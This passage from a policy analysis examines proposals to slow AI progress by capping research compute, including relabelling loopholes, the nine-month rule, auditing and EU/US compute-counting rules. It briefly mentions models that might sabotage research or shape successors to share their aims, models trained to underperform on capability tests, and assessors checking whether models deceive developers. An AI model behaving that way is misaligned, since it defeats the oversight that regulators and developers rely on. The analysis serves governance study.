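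Freixas and colleagues find that the planner may do better by offering more generous terms in the first year, so that a productive firm loses more by holding back. A compute regulator might similarly give extra allowance to developers that disclose results early. The reward would have to exceed what developers expected to lose from a tighter limit, so it could undo much of the tightening.

### Promising not to change the rule

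The regulator could also fix the growth rate for several years, so that a result announced today wouldn't affect next year's allowance. Freixas and colleagues show that their planner never does worse by committing in advance, because it could always commit to what it would have done anyway. But they explain that planners rarely do so because a planner may not be believed, a successor may not honour the promise, and a plan that covers everything the planner might learn later takes a lot of work to write.

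Being able to respond to new information is especially important in regulating AI. A regulator that promised 50% growth a year for five years would be committed to an allowance 7.6 times the present one, whatever it learned about the models in the meantime.

The Soviet Union tried longer commitments at least twice. A reform that began in 1971 was supposed to fix the terms of managers' bonuses for each five-year plan. Weitzman thought this would considerably weaken the ratchet effect but not eliminate it, since managers still expected good results to count against them in the next plan. He also noted that the instructions allowed changes in extraordinary situations and planners had altered earlier schemes. In the 1980s, reformers under Gorbachev again lengthened the plan period to five years, but Linz reports that the ratchet effect continued because managers' bonuses still depended mainly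 on annual targets.

Regulated utilities have the same problem. Freixas and colleagues mention the efficient firm whose regulator keeps lowering the price it may charge, but they offer no data on how longer commitments affect such firms. Surveys of managers by Matějka and colleagues provide some indirect support for commitment, since good results were followed by targets that seemed easier, especially where long-term promises were credible. But those managers worked for companies that could benefit from keeping their promises, while an AI regulator would face elections, accidents and pressure from other countries.

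A fixed period also gives developers the most reason to hide results near its end. A developer with a breakthrough in the first year of a five-year term would have to conceal it for years to influence the next review, but in the last year a delay of a few months might be enough. The regulator could avoid this by letting each year's results affect only the growth rate five years later, so that no year is unusually important. But it would then respond to every discovery five years late unless it kept an exception for emergencies, and that exception would still give developers a reason to hide anything that might trigger it.

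Better access would let the regulator depend less on what developers choose to announce. The outside evaluators Amodei proposed could see a strong result before its release, so a developer couldn't influence the January review just by waiting until February to publish. It could still postpone the training run or the test that would produce the result.

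## Two proposals of 2026 to limit research compute: relabelling, stockpiling and the nine-month rule

A regulator that monitored only large training runs would miss most of the computing used to develop AI. Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), estimates that final training runs use only about 10% of a company's research compute. The rest goes to experiments, failed runs, data generation and other work through which researchers find better algorithms. Calero's proposal, published in June 2026, and the AI Futures Project's, published that August, would both limit research compute as a whole. Both therefore depend on distinguishing research from the other uses of a company's chips.

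### Calero's cap, tax and backstop

Calero thinks society can prepare best for a dangerous capability shortly before AI reaches it, so he wants progress to be slow then. A six-month pause that ends too early wouldn't help, because chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause and progress would rebound when it ended. He prefers a calendar schedule, with caps that rise at a rate the regulator can adjust.

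He proposes a yearly cap on each company's research compute, a progressive tax below that cap, and a separate cap on the size of any single training run. The tax would start at a level high enough to spare small companies. The regulator could raise a company's research cap if it approved the company's case for managing faster progress safely.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example makes one final run of 100 units each year. By Calero's ratio, its research uses about 1,000 units in total. Suppose also that its chips perform 4,000 units a year, and that the other 3,000 go to running finished models for customers (inference).

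The 10% figure is based on an estimate for one company in one year and some financial disclosures by smaller Chinese developers, and Calero warns that the ratio may change. If a regulator set research caps by multiplying each company's known training run by ten, the error could be large. For example, if a developer's final run used 100 units of compute and was really 20% of its research total, the developer would be using 500 units for research, and a cap of 1,000 would let it double that amount at once.

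The cap on single runs is meant to stop a company from using its whole research allowance on one model. Without it, the company could train a model with 1,000 units of compute instead of 100 and stay within its yearly cap. The company could still get around the single-run cap by training a model in a chain of ten smaller runs, each continuing from the last, unless the cap also counted the compute used in earlier runs.

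Calero concedes that a cap on each company would give companies a reason to split, and says the regulator would need to prevent this or add together the compute of related companies. The tax would also give them a reason to split. If it starts at 200 units, a company that uses 1,000 pays tax on 800, while five companies that use 200 each pay nothing. The regulator could identify ordinary subsidiaries from ownership records. It would be harder to deal with a developer that invests in ten independent start-ups and buys the one that finds something useful, because the start-ups did the computing under their own caps.

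Even without splitting, a uniform cap holds back only the leading companies, so followers catch up. Calero adds that ideas spread between companies through publication and other channels, so a cap on the whole field might also be necessary.

### Research booked as inference

A company could also record research as inference. As a rough check, Calero suggests subtracting the company's inference from everything its chips could have done and comparing the remainder with the research it reports. He also expects regulators to use companies' internal records, since companies already track their compute carefully. He acknowledges that the subtraction doesn't help if the inference figure is false. For this case he relies on the run cap, because a very large training run is much harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments.

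The tax makes false reporting profitable even for a company well below its cap, because every unit of research compute it reports as inference reduces its bill.

Some cases are unclear even when the company is honest. For example, a model that generates training data is performing inference, and the finance department may use the same model as the researchers. Calero would count any computing or use of another company's models that the company controls, if the outputs benefit its research. He would include failed runs and count operations rather than money or chip hours. Counting by benefit to research is sensible, but it requires an auditor to know how the company used the outputs.

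### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project would limit research compute indirectly, by requiring companies to use at least a certain share of their compute for inference for outside customers, perhaps 70%, and another share for published safety research, perhaps 25%. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training. As a stopgap, a government could set the customer share at 100%, which would amount to a pause.

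A developer with 4,000 units would have 2,800 for customers, 1,000 for safety and 200 for its own research. It could double its own research by relabelling 200 units, or one in fourteen of those it books as customer use. An auditor who could measure customer use to within 5% would be uncertain about 140 units, or 70% of the permitted research. Under Calero's cap, the same 5% error on 3,000 units of inference is 150 units, or 15% of the permitted research. A stricter limit on research therefore requires auditors to measure inference more precisely.

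A constant share also cuts research compute only once. Suppose the developer used 1,000 units for research before the rule and 200 afterwards. If its total compute then grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the growth in chip sales, its 5% research share would be back to 1,000 units in about 21 months. The shares therefore don't limit the growth rate by themselves, although the government could make them do so by raising the minimums.

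The developer could speed this up by giving inference away. Each extra unit of research compute requires 14 more units for customers and five more for safety. That is expensive, but a company with spare chips might offer free credits to friendly start-ups that run pointless queries, which resembles wasting compute to earn a higher allowance.

The AI Futures Project modelled what would happen if companies adopted these minimums once AI could fully automate software engineering. It assumed that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on capabilities. Most of the extra time would come while capabilities were still relatively low. The group would prefer to gain it later, when AI is more dangerous but also more helpful for safety research.

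It therefore wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the minimums, which gives companies a reason to make their models look weak. To counter this, the group proposes training models briefly on research tasks before testing them, and having AI auditors search the company's work for signs that it taught a model to underperform. A deeper difficulty may be that nobody can measure the frontier, as Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and writer, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*.

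### Data made before it is needed

During a pause, a developer can't train its next model but may still prepare training data for it. The AI Futures Project names this as one of the main weaknesses of its stopgap, along with engineers continuing to make inference more efficient. If every chip must serve outside customers, the company can't openly generate data for itself, but it could stockpile data before the pause or arrange for a customer to order the work. A looser pause that banned only training would let it generate data throughout.

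A simple calculation shows how much of the work a developer could do early. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with six for training on it. If the developer generates ten attempts at each task and keeps the best, each token it keeps costs about 20 operations per parameter to produce. Generation then accounts for 20 of the 26 operations, or 77%, so less than a quarter of the computing remains when training resumes. (This assumes that the same model generates the data and learns from it, and ignores the cost of grading the attempts.)

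Stockpiling data this way amounts to banking compute, but the stock is just a set of files and doesn't appear in the regulator's records as a saved allowance would. The data probably loses value over time, since a better model could produce better examples. To account for stockpiling, the regulator would need to know how much compute went into the data and count that amount against the developer's limit when the developer trained on it. In the example, the regulator would count 26 operations per parameter for each token instead of six.

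Calero's yearly cap handles part of this problem, because generated data counts as research in the year the company makes it. Customer logs are harder to handle. Answering a customer's question is inference at the time, but becomes research if the company trains on the answer a year later. If the regulator then counted all the computing behind the logs, a company that trained on one year's worth could use three times its research cap. If the regulator counted none of it, the company could turn most of its customer business into a source of training data that doesn't count towards the cap.

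The AI Futures Project would ban training on customer data and on anything else a company keeps from serving customers. It would also ban companies from buying AI-generated data. Otherwise, an outside firm could rent the developer's model, generate and grade examples, and sell them back to the developer, and all of that computing would count as customer use.

These bans would be hard to enforce. A firm that sells examples written by people can't easily prove that its writers didn't use AI. An outside firm could also publish its data for free, so that the developer bought nothing. And the rule would stop a company from training on a conversation that revealed a dangerous fault, unless the regulator made an exception for safety.

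The chips that serve customers are also a kind of stockpile. The AI Futures Project worries that a large amount of compute kept away from capabilities research could produce very fast progress if an international agreement collapsed. The developer with 4,000 units could raise its research compute from 200 units a year to 4,000, a factor of 20, as quickly as it could stop serving customers.

### The nine-month rule

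As an alternative to minimum shares, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies use only AIs that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months, to conduct or assist with AI research. The rule is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps to build a better one. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it.

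The group's modelling suggests that this would allow faster progress than the minimum shares at low levels of capability, and slower progress at high ones. It also expects the rule to matter most if AI would otherwise improve very quickly. A simplified version of the loop shows why. Let A be the ability of the newest model, and suppose that it improves at a speed proportional to the ability of the model doing the research, which is always L years older:

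dA/dt = k × A(t − L)

The constant k sets the speed of the loop. Ability settles into exponential growth at a yearly rate λ, where λ = k × e^(−λL).

| Wait before a model may do research | Growth a year in a slow loop (k = 1) | Growth a year in a fast loop (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 times | 55 times |
| 14 days | 2.6 | 33 |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 14 |
| 90 days | 2.3 | 10 |
| 9 months | 1.9 | 4 |

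The calculation leaves out human researchers and model training time, so its numbers are only illustrative. Even a nine-month wait makes only a modest difference in the slow loop, while a wait of two or three months removes most of the growth in the fast one.

The shorter waits in the table come from Anthropic's voluntary rule and Amodei's proposed law. According to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod in a reactor. The 14-day wait starts when training ends. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes it as a planned trial, while Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the rule already applies. Freedom Bunker adds that the rule covers only new models that advance the frontier, that safety work is exempt, and that an agency could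 extend the wait under the proposed law. Each of these terms needs a definition. For example, a developer could argue that a model slightly weaker than its best one doesn't advance the frontier.

"Finished" is the hardest term to define. One commenter on the AI Futures Project post objected that it would be difficult to say when training ends, and that capabilities would build up without feedback from real use. For example, a developer might complete pre-training on 1 January, release the model on 1 April after reinforcement learning, and update it every month after that.

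| When the nine months start | When the model may do research | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | 1 October | Keep improving the model through post-training until October |
| First release | 1 January of the next year | Release a weak version early and improve it later |
| Last change to the weights | Nine months after the updates stop | Save a frozen copy every month |

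Only the last definition keeps new training out of the research model. Even then, a developer that trains continuously can always have a model exactly nine months old, because each frozen copy becomes eligible in turn. The developer could also stockpile frozen copies of many specialised versions and choose the best one later, when they really are nine months old.

Checking the age of a frozen copy is fairly easy. The developer could calculate a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and register it with the regulator. An auditor could later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. The auditor would not need a history of the company's compute use, which most growth-rate limits require.

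A safety fix would restart the clock, though, so researchers might keep using a copy with a known fault. If the regulator exempted small fixes, companies would describe improvements as fixes. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the software around the model. A nine-month-old model becomes more useful if engineers give it better tools or let it work on each problem for longer.

The newest model could also write a detailed research plan for an old one to carry out. The rule forbids this because the new model is assisting, but an auditor would have to trace where the plan came from. An outside contractor could do the same with the public version of the new model. The AI Futures Project accepts that auditors would have to inspect a model's work and decide whether it counts as AI research, and thinks they could do this after some practice. It wants to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring,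 but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

### Who would catch the evasion

The AI Futures Project relies mainly on auditors who work inside the company with about as much access as a privileged employee. They would check that claimed customer use really served customers, and that the company wasn't training on forbidden data. The group thinks that if penalties were harsh enough, employee interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute. Later, technical proof of what chips are doing could supplement both.

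Employees are well placed to catch relabelling. An engineer knows that a job recorded as customer inference was really an experiment, while the records may look ordinary to an outsider. Moving hundreds of units would probably involve many people, any of whom could report it. Employees would be less likely to notice a contractor that generates data for the developer.

Under the group's proposal, companies would publish the results and nearly all the code from research done with the safety share. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors, so auditors wouldn't have to decide whether each experiment was really about safety. But a company might avoid using its best code in work it had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant. It could also hide a useful result among thousands of dull ones,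 where only its own staff would know to look.

The group suggests starting with a share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raising it to 25% once the arrangement works. Safety researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold particular details, but the auditors would make sure that any progress on capabilities was disclosed.

The closest existing example is at Anthropic, which has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, employee-level access to its systems, according to the AI Futures Project. OpenAI has a more restricted programme. On 16 November, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI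 pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They will study, for example, whether models deceive their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The tasks ITPro describes do not include checking how OpenAI divides its compute. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, limited to reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, whereas an audit of a yearly limit would have to continue all year.

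The arrangements for talking to staff are more worrying for a system that depends on whistleblowers. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group and gave feedback on the AI Futures Project's proposals, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

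In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. An auditor who depends on employees to point out mislabelled jobs would find far fewer of them in a company where employees have that fear.

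Auditors also have to review a huge amount of material. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in in July had six days on site and used AI agents for much of the analysis, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A year of compute records would contain far more material than one incident, but the material would be more uniform, so automated checks might work better.

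Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it falls short of OpenAI's earlier promise of employee-level access. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post had warned that even METR's access at Anthropic is voluntary. A company can cooperate while an audit causes it little inconvenience, then narrow the access once a finding would restrict its training. Another commenter pointed to banking, where examiners have a legal right of access. Auditors of research compute would need the same right, because the companies with the most to hide would be the first to withdraw.

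### Objections, and trials since August

The AI Futures Project recommends pilots of all its proposals, beginning with a safety share of 5 to 20%. As of early December 2026, no government or company appears to have tried a minimum share. Anthropic's 14-day wait is the closest thing to a trial of the nine-month rule.

Legal authority is one obstacle. The AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could require pacing almost immediately. A commenter replied that no existing statute clearly allows it, and that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Companies could agree on common shares themselves, but *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the US law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat agreements to slow development as illegal limits on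 competition.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at IFP aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. Beyond a danger threshold, they would use incentives to move resources into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. A company could still relabel its work to collect the incentive, but auditors would have nothing to check until the threshold was passed. Fist and colleagues also support legal protection for whistleblowers, which would be useful under any of these rules.

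Another common objection is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely.

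According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Under such a rule, the regulator would measure the model itself, so a developer would gain nothing by booking research compute as inference. The developer would instead have a reason to influence the test or withhold its best model from it.

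## EU and US rules for counting the compute in a model

A regulator that limits compute instead of measured ability has to decide which operations belong to which model. The European Union, California and New York have each written rules for this. Under their laws, a developer that passes a fixed compute threshold takes on extra duties, such as assessing serious risks or publishing its safety protocols, but the laws don't ban any model because of its size.

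In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny, partly because it correlates with capability and risk. A rough count is enough for that purpose. Under a growth-rate limit, the count would also determine how much compute a developer may use for training the next year, so small differences in the counting rules would matter much more.

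Suppose a developer trains a base model with 60 units of compute, where one unit is 10^24 FLOP. The next year, it uses 30 more units to continue the training and 20 for reinforcement learning. It then uses 4 units to generate training data with the finished model and 8 units to train a second, smaller model on that data. The EU's threshold is 10 units, and the thresholds in California and New York are 100 units.

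### The EU's cumulative count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but must prove it.

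The Act gives only a short description of cumulative compute. The details are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating non-public training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If a developer merges models or starts from existing weights, it must also count the compute that produced the original weights.

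The exclusions are just as important. Developers needn't count:

- generated data that is publicly accessible, because they may be unable to tell it from other public data;
- tests that don't improve the model;
- experiments that only taught the researchers something;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning;
- the repetition of calculations to save memory;
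- the training of the parent model in distillation.

In the example, the first model's total is 60 + 30 + 20 = 110 units. The second model's total is 12 units if the developer keeps the generated data private and 8 if it publishes the data. Neither total includes the 110 units for the first model, which is the second model's teacher. Since the threshold is 10, publishing the data would remove the presumption of systemic risk without changing the second model's weights.

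A developer could go further and never release the teacher. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. However, the guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product for others. A regulator could argue that this covers a teacher used only to produce a commercial model. The developer would then have separate obligations for the teacher, but the teacher's compute still wouldn't count toward the student's total.

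The guidelines' annex on counting clearly excludes the parent model's training compute, but not all lawyers read the guidelines this way. The Technology's Legal Edge article *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) concludes that a smaller variant of a large model remains a general-purpose model if the large one qualified. One passage of the guidelines partly supports this, because it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and then adopts a broad definition of "model".

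### Later training and the one-third test

Under EU rules, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the same developer later does to it, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. So the continued training and reinforcement learning in the example add to the total, even if the developer sells the result under a new name. A developer therefore cannot reset the count by dividing the work into several runs.

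The rule is different if another company does the later training. That company becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification makes a significant difference. The European Commission's indicative threshold for this is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a relative threshold because changing a large model takes more compute than making the same change to a small one. It conceded that few modifications would currently exceed the threshold.

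If a second company did the 30 units of continued training, it would become a provider, because 30 is more than a third of the original model's 60 units. A company that added only the 20 units of reinforcement learning to the resulting 90-unit model would not become a provider, because the threshold would then be 30 units.

Companies often keep their training compute secret. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original total must use a third of the relevant legal threshold as its limit instead, which is 3.3 units for a model with systemic risk. A company modifying the 60-unit base therefore has a strong reason to ask for the total, because its limit is 20 units if it knows the total and 3.3 if it doesn't.

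The guidelines don't explain how to treat a series of modifications by different companies. If four companies in turn each added 20 units to the 60-unit base, the final model would contain 140 units, though none of the four would have used more than a third of the original total. The test works reasonably well for its purpose of deciding who must document and assess a modified model. But it doesn't produce the model's total compute, which a limit on the growth of models would need.

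The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. The changes that Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes do not affect how developers count training compute, and the National Law Review reports that the rules for general-purpose models continued as planned. (Mayer Brown gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025.) The threshold remains at 10^25 floating-point operations. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months and that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

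### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The developer in the example has used 90 units after the continued training, so it passes the 100-unit threshold only during reinforcement learning.

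The exact definition of reinforcement learning then becomes important. Suppose the developer used 15 of the 20 units to generate attempts at tasks, many of which it discarded, and 5 to change the weights. The natural reading is that all 20 count, but a developer that counted only the last 5 would report 95 units and claim to be below the threshold. The EU's explicit rule on discarded data makes that claim much harder to defend.

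SB 53 has no obvious equivalent of the one-third test. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the count as cumulative across the original training and later modifications. On that reading, a company that added 20 units to someone else's 90-unit model would have a frontier model, but in the EU it wouldn't become a provider. The count is less clear when a developer merges two models, because the merged model has more than one original training run.

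Neither Orrick nor the Future of Privacy Forum mentions a rule for generated data or distillation. The second model in the example would probably count as 8 units, far below the threshold.

New York briefly had a law that covered distillation. The RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it in December 2025, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to models distilled from them using more than $5 million of compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original model's compute also had to cost more than $100 million.

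Training the second model with 8 units would take about 4.5 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at half their maximum speed. The cost would exceed $5 million at any price above about $1.11 per chip-hour. The original law would therefore probably have covered this model, if its teacher was expensive enough.

Even so, the definition had gaps. It described distillation as a supervised technique that uses a larger model to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities" (Skadden). A developer could have avoided it by making the student model as large as the teacher, or by using the teacher only to grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning. The rule also produced only a yes-or-no result, so it couldn't have supplied the compute total that a growth-rate limit requires.

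New York removed the distillation rule and both dollar thresholds in an amendment signed on 27 March 2026. The amended law follows California's definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Counting rule | First model | Second model | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, generated data kept private | 110 units | 12 units | Training of the teacher |
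| EU, generated data published | 110 | 8 | Training of the teacher and the generated data |
| California, and New York as amended | 110 | Probably 8 | Training of the teacher and probably the generated data |
| Everything upstream | 110 | 122 | None |

### From one crossing to a total every year

A developer needs to pass a threshold only once. In the EU, the example's developer should estimate the total before pre-training begins, and would see that 60 units is well above 10. The later 50 units can't change the model's classification, so a mistake in counting them does little harm. An auditor who has established that a model contains at least 10 units can stop counting.

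Under a growth-rate limit, the auditor needs the actual total every year, calculated using the same definition. The regulator also has to choose what the total covers. In the example, the developer trained the base model in year 1 and did everything else in year 2. If the limit permits 50% growth, each of the following measures may rise to 90 units in year 2.

| What the regulator compares | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
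|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single training stage | 60 units | 30 units | −50% |
| Cumulative compute in the largest model | 60 | 110 | +83% |
| All training and data generation by the company | 60 | 62 | +3% |

The same work breaks the limit on cumulative compute but easily satisfies the other two.

The EU's tolerance for error would also be too generous. The European Commission accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Suppose a developer used 100 units of compute in year 1 but reported 143, and used 279 in year 2 but reported 214. Both reports are within the margin, and together they show growth of 50% when the true growth is 179%.

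Changes to the definition cause a similar problem. The Commission's list of exclusions may change as technology evolves, which is sensible for a threshold. Its position on distillation has already changed once. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) cites an earlier draft of the guidelines that supported counting teacher models. If a regulator started counting teacher models, the second model's total would jump from 12 units to 122 although the developer had done nothing new. To make the years comparable, the regulator would also have to recalculate the baseline, which requires detailed records of old models.

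The best definition may also depend on whether developers want their compute to look smaller or larger than it is. Casper and colleagues object to excluding repeated calculations because they want to stop developers from making large projects look small. In a baseline year, however, developers want to look large, and the exclusion stops them from using repeated calculations to inflate the total by up to a third. A regulator could require developers to report repeated calculations separately, and use that figure to check their chip records without adding it to the baseline.

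### Shared bases, hidden teachers

Cumulative totals are useful for describing individual models, but adding them together can be badly misleading because it can count the same training more than once. Suppose the developer also uses 15 units to turn its 60-unit base into a coding model. The coding model's total is 75 units and the main model's is 110, so the two add up to 185. But the developer performed only 125 units of training, because the sum counts the base's 60 units twice.

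Double counting is harmless under a threshold because a threshold applies to each model separately. If a growth-rate limit summed the counts across models, it would discourage variants that need little extra training after the limit began and encourage them beforehand. A developer that made ten variants of the base in the baseline year, with one unit of extra training each, would record 610 units for 70 units of work.

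The EU's broad definition of a model avoids some of this by treating variants from one pre-training run as the same model. Taken literally, though, it would make the main model and the coding model a single model of 125 units, even though neither set of weights received more than 110. If the two were merged, an auditor who added 75 and 110 would get 185 units, but the correct total is again 125. The auditor has to know that the models share a base to avoid counting it twice.

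Distillation causes the opposite error. Suppose a rule limits every model to 90 units of compute, and a developer trains five specialist models from scratch with 80 units each. If it merges their weights, the EU's method gives the result a total of 400 units. If it instead uses 10 units to generate data from all five and 70 to train a new model on that data, the total is only 80. The new model may not be able to do everything the five specialists could, but the developer has an obvious reason to try this, because the total stays under the limit.

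Excluding auxiliary models gives developers a smaller version of the same advantage. A developer could extensively train a model to judge answers, then use it to improve the main model with relatively little reinforcement learning.

Public data is the hardest case to correct. If a developer publishes its teacher model's output, a competitor can train on it without knowing how much compute produced it. The 4 units used to generate the data could be counted if the publisher had kept a record. But the data also reflects the 110 units that went into the teacher, and there is no agreed way to assign a share of those units to anyone who downloads the data.

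### Counting everything upstream

The strictest solution is to count every computation in a model's causal history. An auditor would trace the model back through its weights and data to every earlier model that contributed, and count each operation only once so that a shared base doesn't inflate the result. For the second model in the example, this gives 60 + 30 + 20 + 4 + 8 = 122 units. The five specialists and their student would total 480.

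This works well for a small family of models at one company. It fails once the models are trained on text from the open web, which is full of text written by earlier AI models. Suppose the systems that wrote that text took 1,000 units of compute to train. A start-up that trained a small model with 1 unit would have a total of 1,001, while a large developer that used 150 units would have a total of 1,150. The large developer's total would be only about 15% higher, even though it did 150 times as much computing.

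A limit based on such totals could even be looser than one that ignored inherited compute. If the large developer could raise its total by 50%, its next model could contain 1,725 units. A new model trained from scratch would inherit the same 1,000 from the web, so the developer could use 725 for its own work, nearly five times what it used before. With a common ceiling of, say, 500 units, nobody could train on the web.

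Weighting the teacher's compute by its share of the training data doesn't solve this. If 1% of the second model's data came from its teacher, the auditor could assign it 1% of the teacher's 110 units, but a small set of excellent solutions may be worth more than the other 99% of the data. Distillation is a loophole precisely because a student can learn from relatively few examples, as Casper and colleagues describe. Assigning all 110 units is just as arbitrary, since a single paragraph from the teacher would then count as much as a million paragraphs.

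People and tools are also part of a model's causal history. Researchers learn from failed runs, and one model may write the code that trains the next. If the compute behind all of these contributions counted, the total for nearly every new model at a company would include nearly all the company's earlier computing. That total would describe the company's history much better than it described any particular model.

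Casper and colleagues propose a more practical version. They would count all the compute the developer uses upstream of the final system, including compute for teacher models and data, and require an itemised report with reasons for every estimate. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute they took, but can estimate it from the price. Work done only to reduce risks to society would be exempt if the developer could show that it didn't also make the model more capable.

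They would also exempt resources that were already openly available, because records of their origins are often inconsistent and anyone can use them. A developer could abuse this by releasing a half-finished model and then continuing to train it without counting the compute already used, so they suggest counting the developer's own releases from about the previous six months. That might be enough for a threshold, but a growth-rate limit lasts for years, so it would have to count a developer's own releases indefinitely. Otherwise, a developer could release its base model in January, wait until August and continue training it with a counted total that starts at zero.

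Even that wouldn't stop two companies from building on each other's open models without a formal agreement. The exemption is probably still necessary, because without it a small company could use up its entire allowance by downloading one open model.

### Limiting the company

Casper and colleagues mention the simpler option of regulating developers or whole families of models instead of individual models. A growth-rate limit on a company's yearly compute avoids most of the attribution problems. The regulator counts each operation once, in the year the company performs it, and doesn't have to decide whether a variant is a new model or how much of a teacher model's compute to count toward its student. Publishing the generated data no longer helps the company, because the 4 units used to produce it already count.

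Frequent updates also matter less if the rule counts a company's total compute instead of each model's. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn that such updates make it increasingly difficult to distinguish new models from modified ones. They add that cloud companies might be able to check how much computing a customer does without seeing proprietary information. That check would work well for a company's total, but it wouldn't show which model the computing was for.

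The American laws have moved partly in this direction. Both states now impose additional duties on "large frontier developers", companies whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York originally used spending on compute instead. Revenue is easier to audit but less closely related to the risk. A laboratory that spends $2 billion of investors' money on training and earns $50 million would escape these duties. The duties also apply only if the company has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, so the states still need to count compute by model.

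Companies can still get around a company limit by splitting and relabelling, and the limit doesn't count inherited compute. If a company downloads an open model containing 110 units of compute, those units don't count toward its limit. With an allowance of 90 units, it can then build a model containing 200 without breaking the limit.

A company total also doesn't prevent a sudden jump in the compute used for the largest model, so the regulator might add a limit on the cumulative compute in that model. With 50% growth permitted on each measure, the developer could do the 30 units of continued training in year 2, bringing its main model to exactly 90, but would have to postpone the 20 units of reinforcement learning until year 3. The regulator would need full histories only for the few models large enough to approach the per-model limit, and could rely on company totals for the rest.

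## OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-6: continuous training and the end of clear generations

A limit on growth from one model to the next requires identifying each new model's predecessor. OpenAI's model numbers show why a regulator couldn't rely on developers' numbering to do this.

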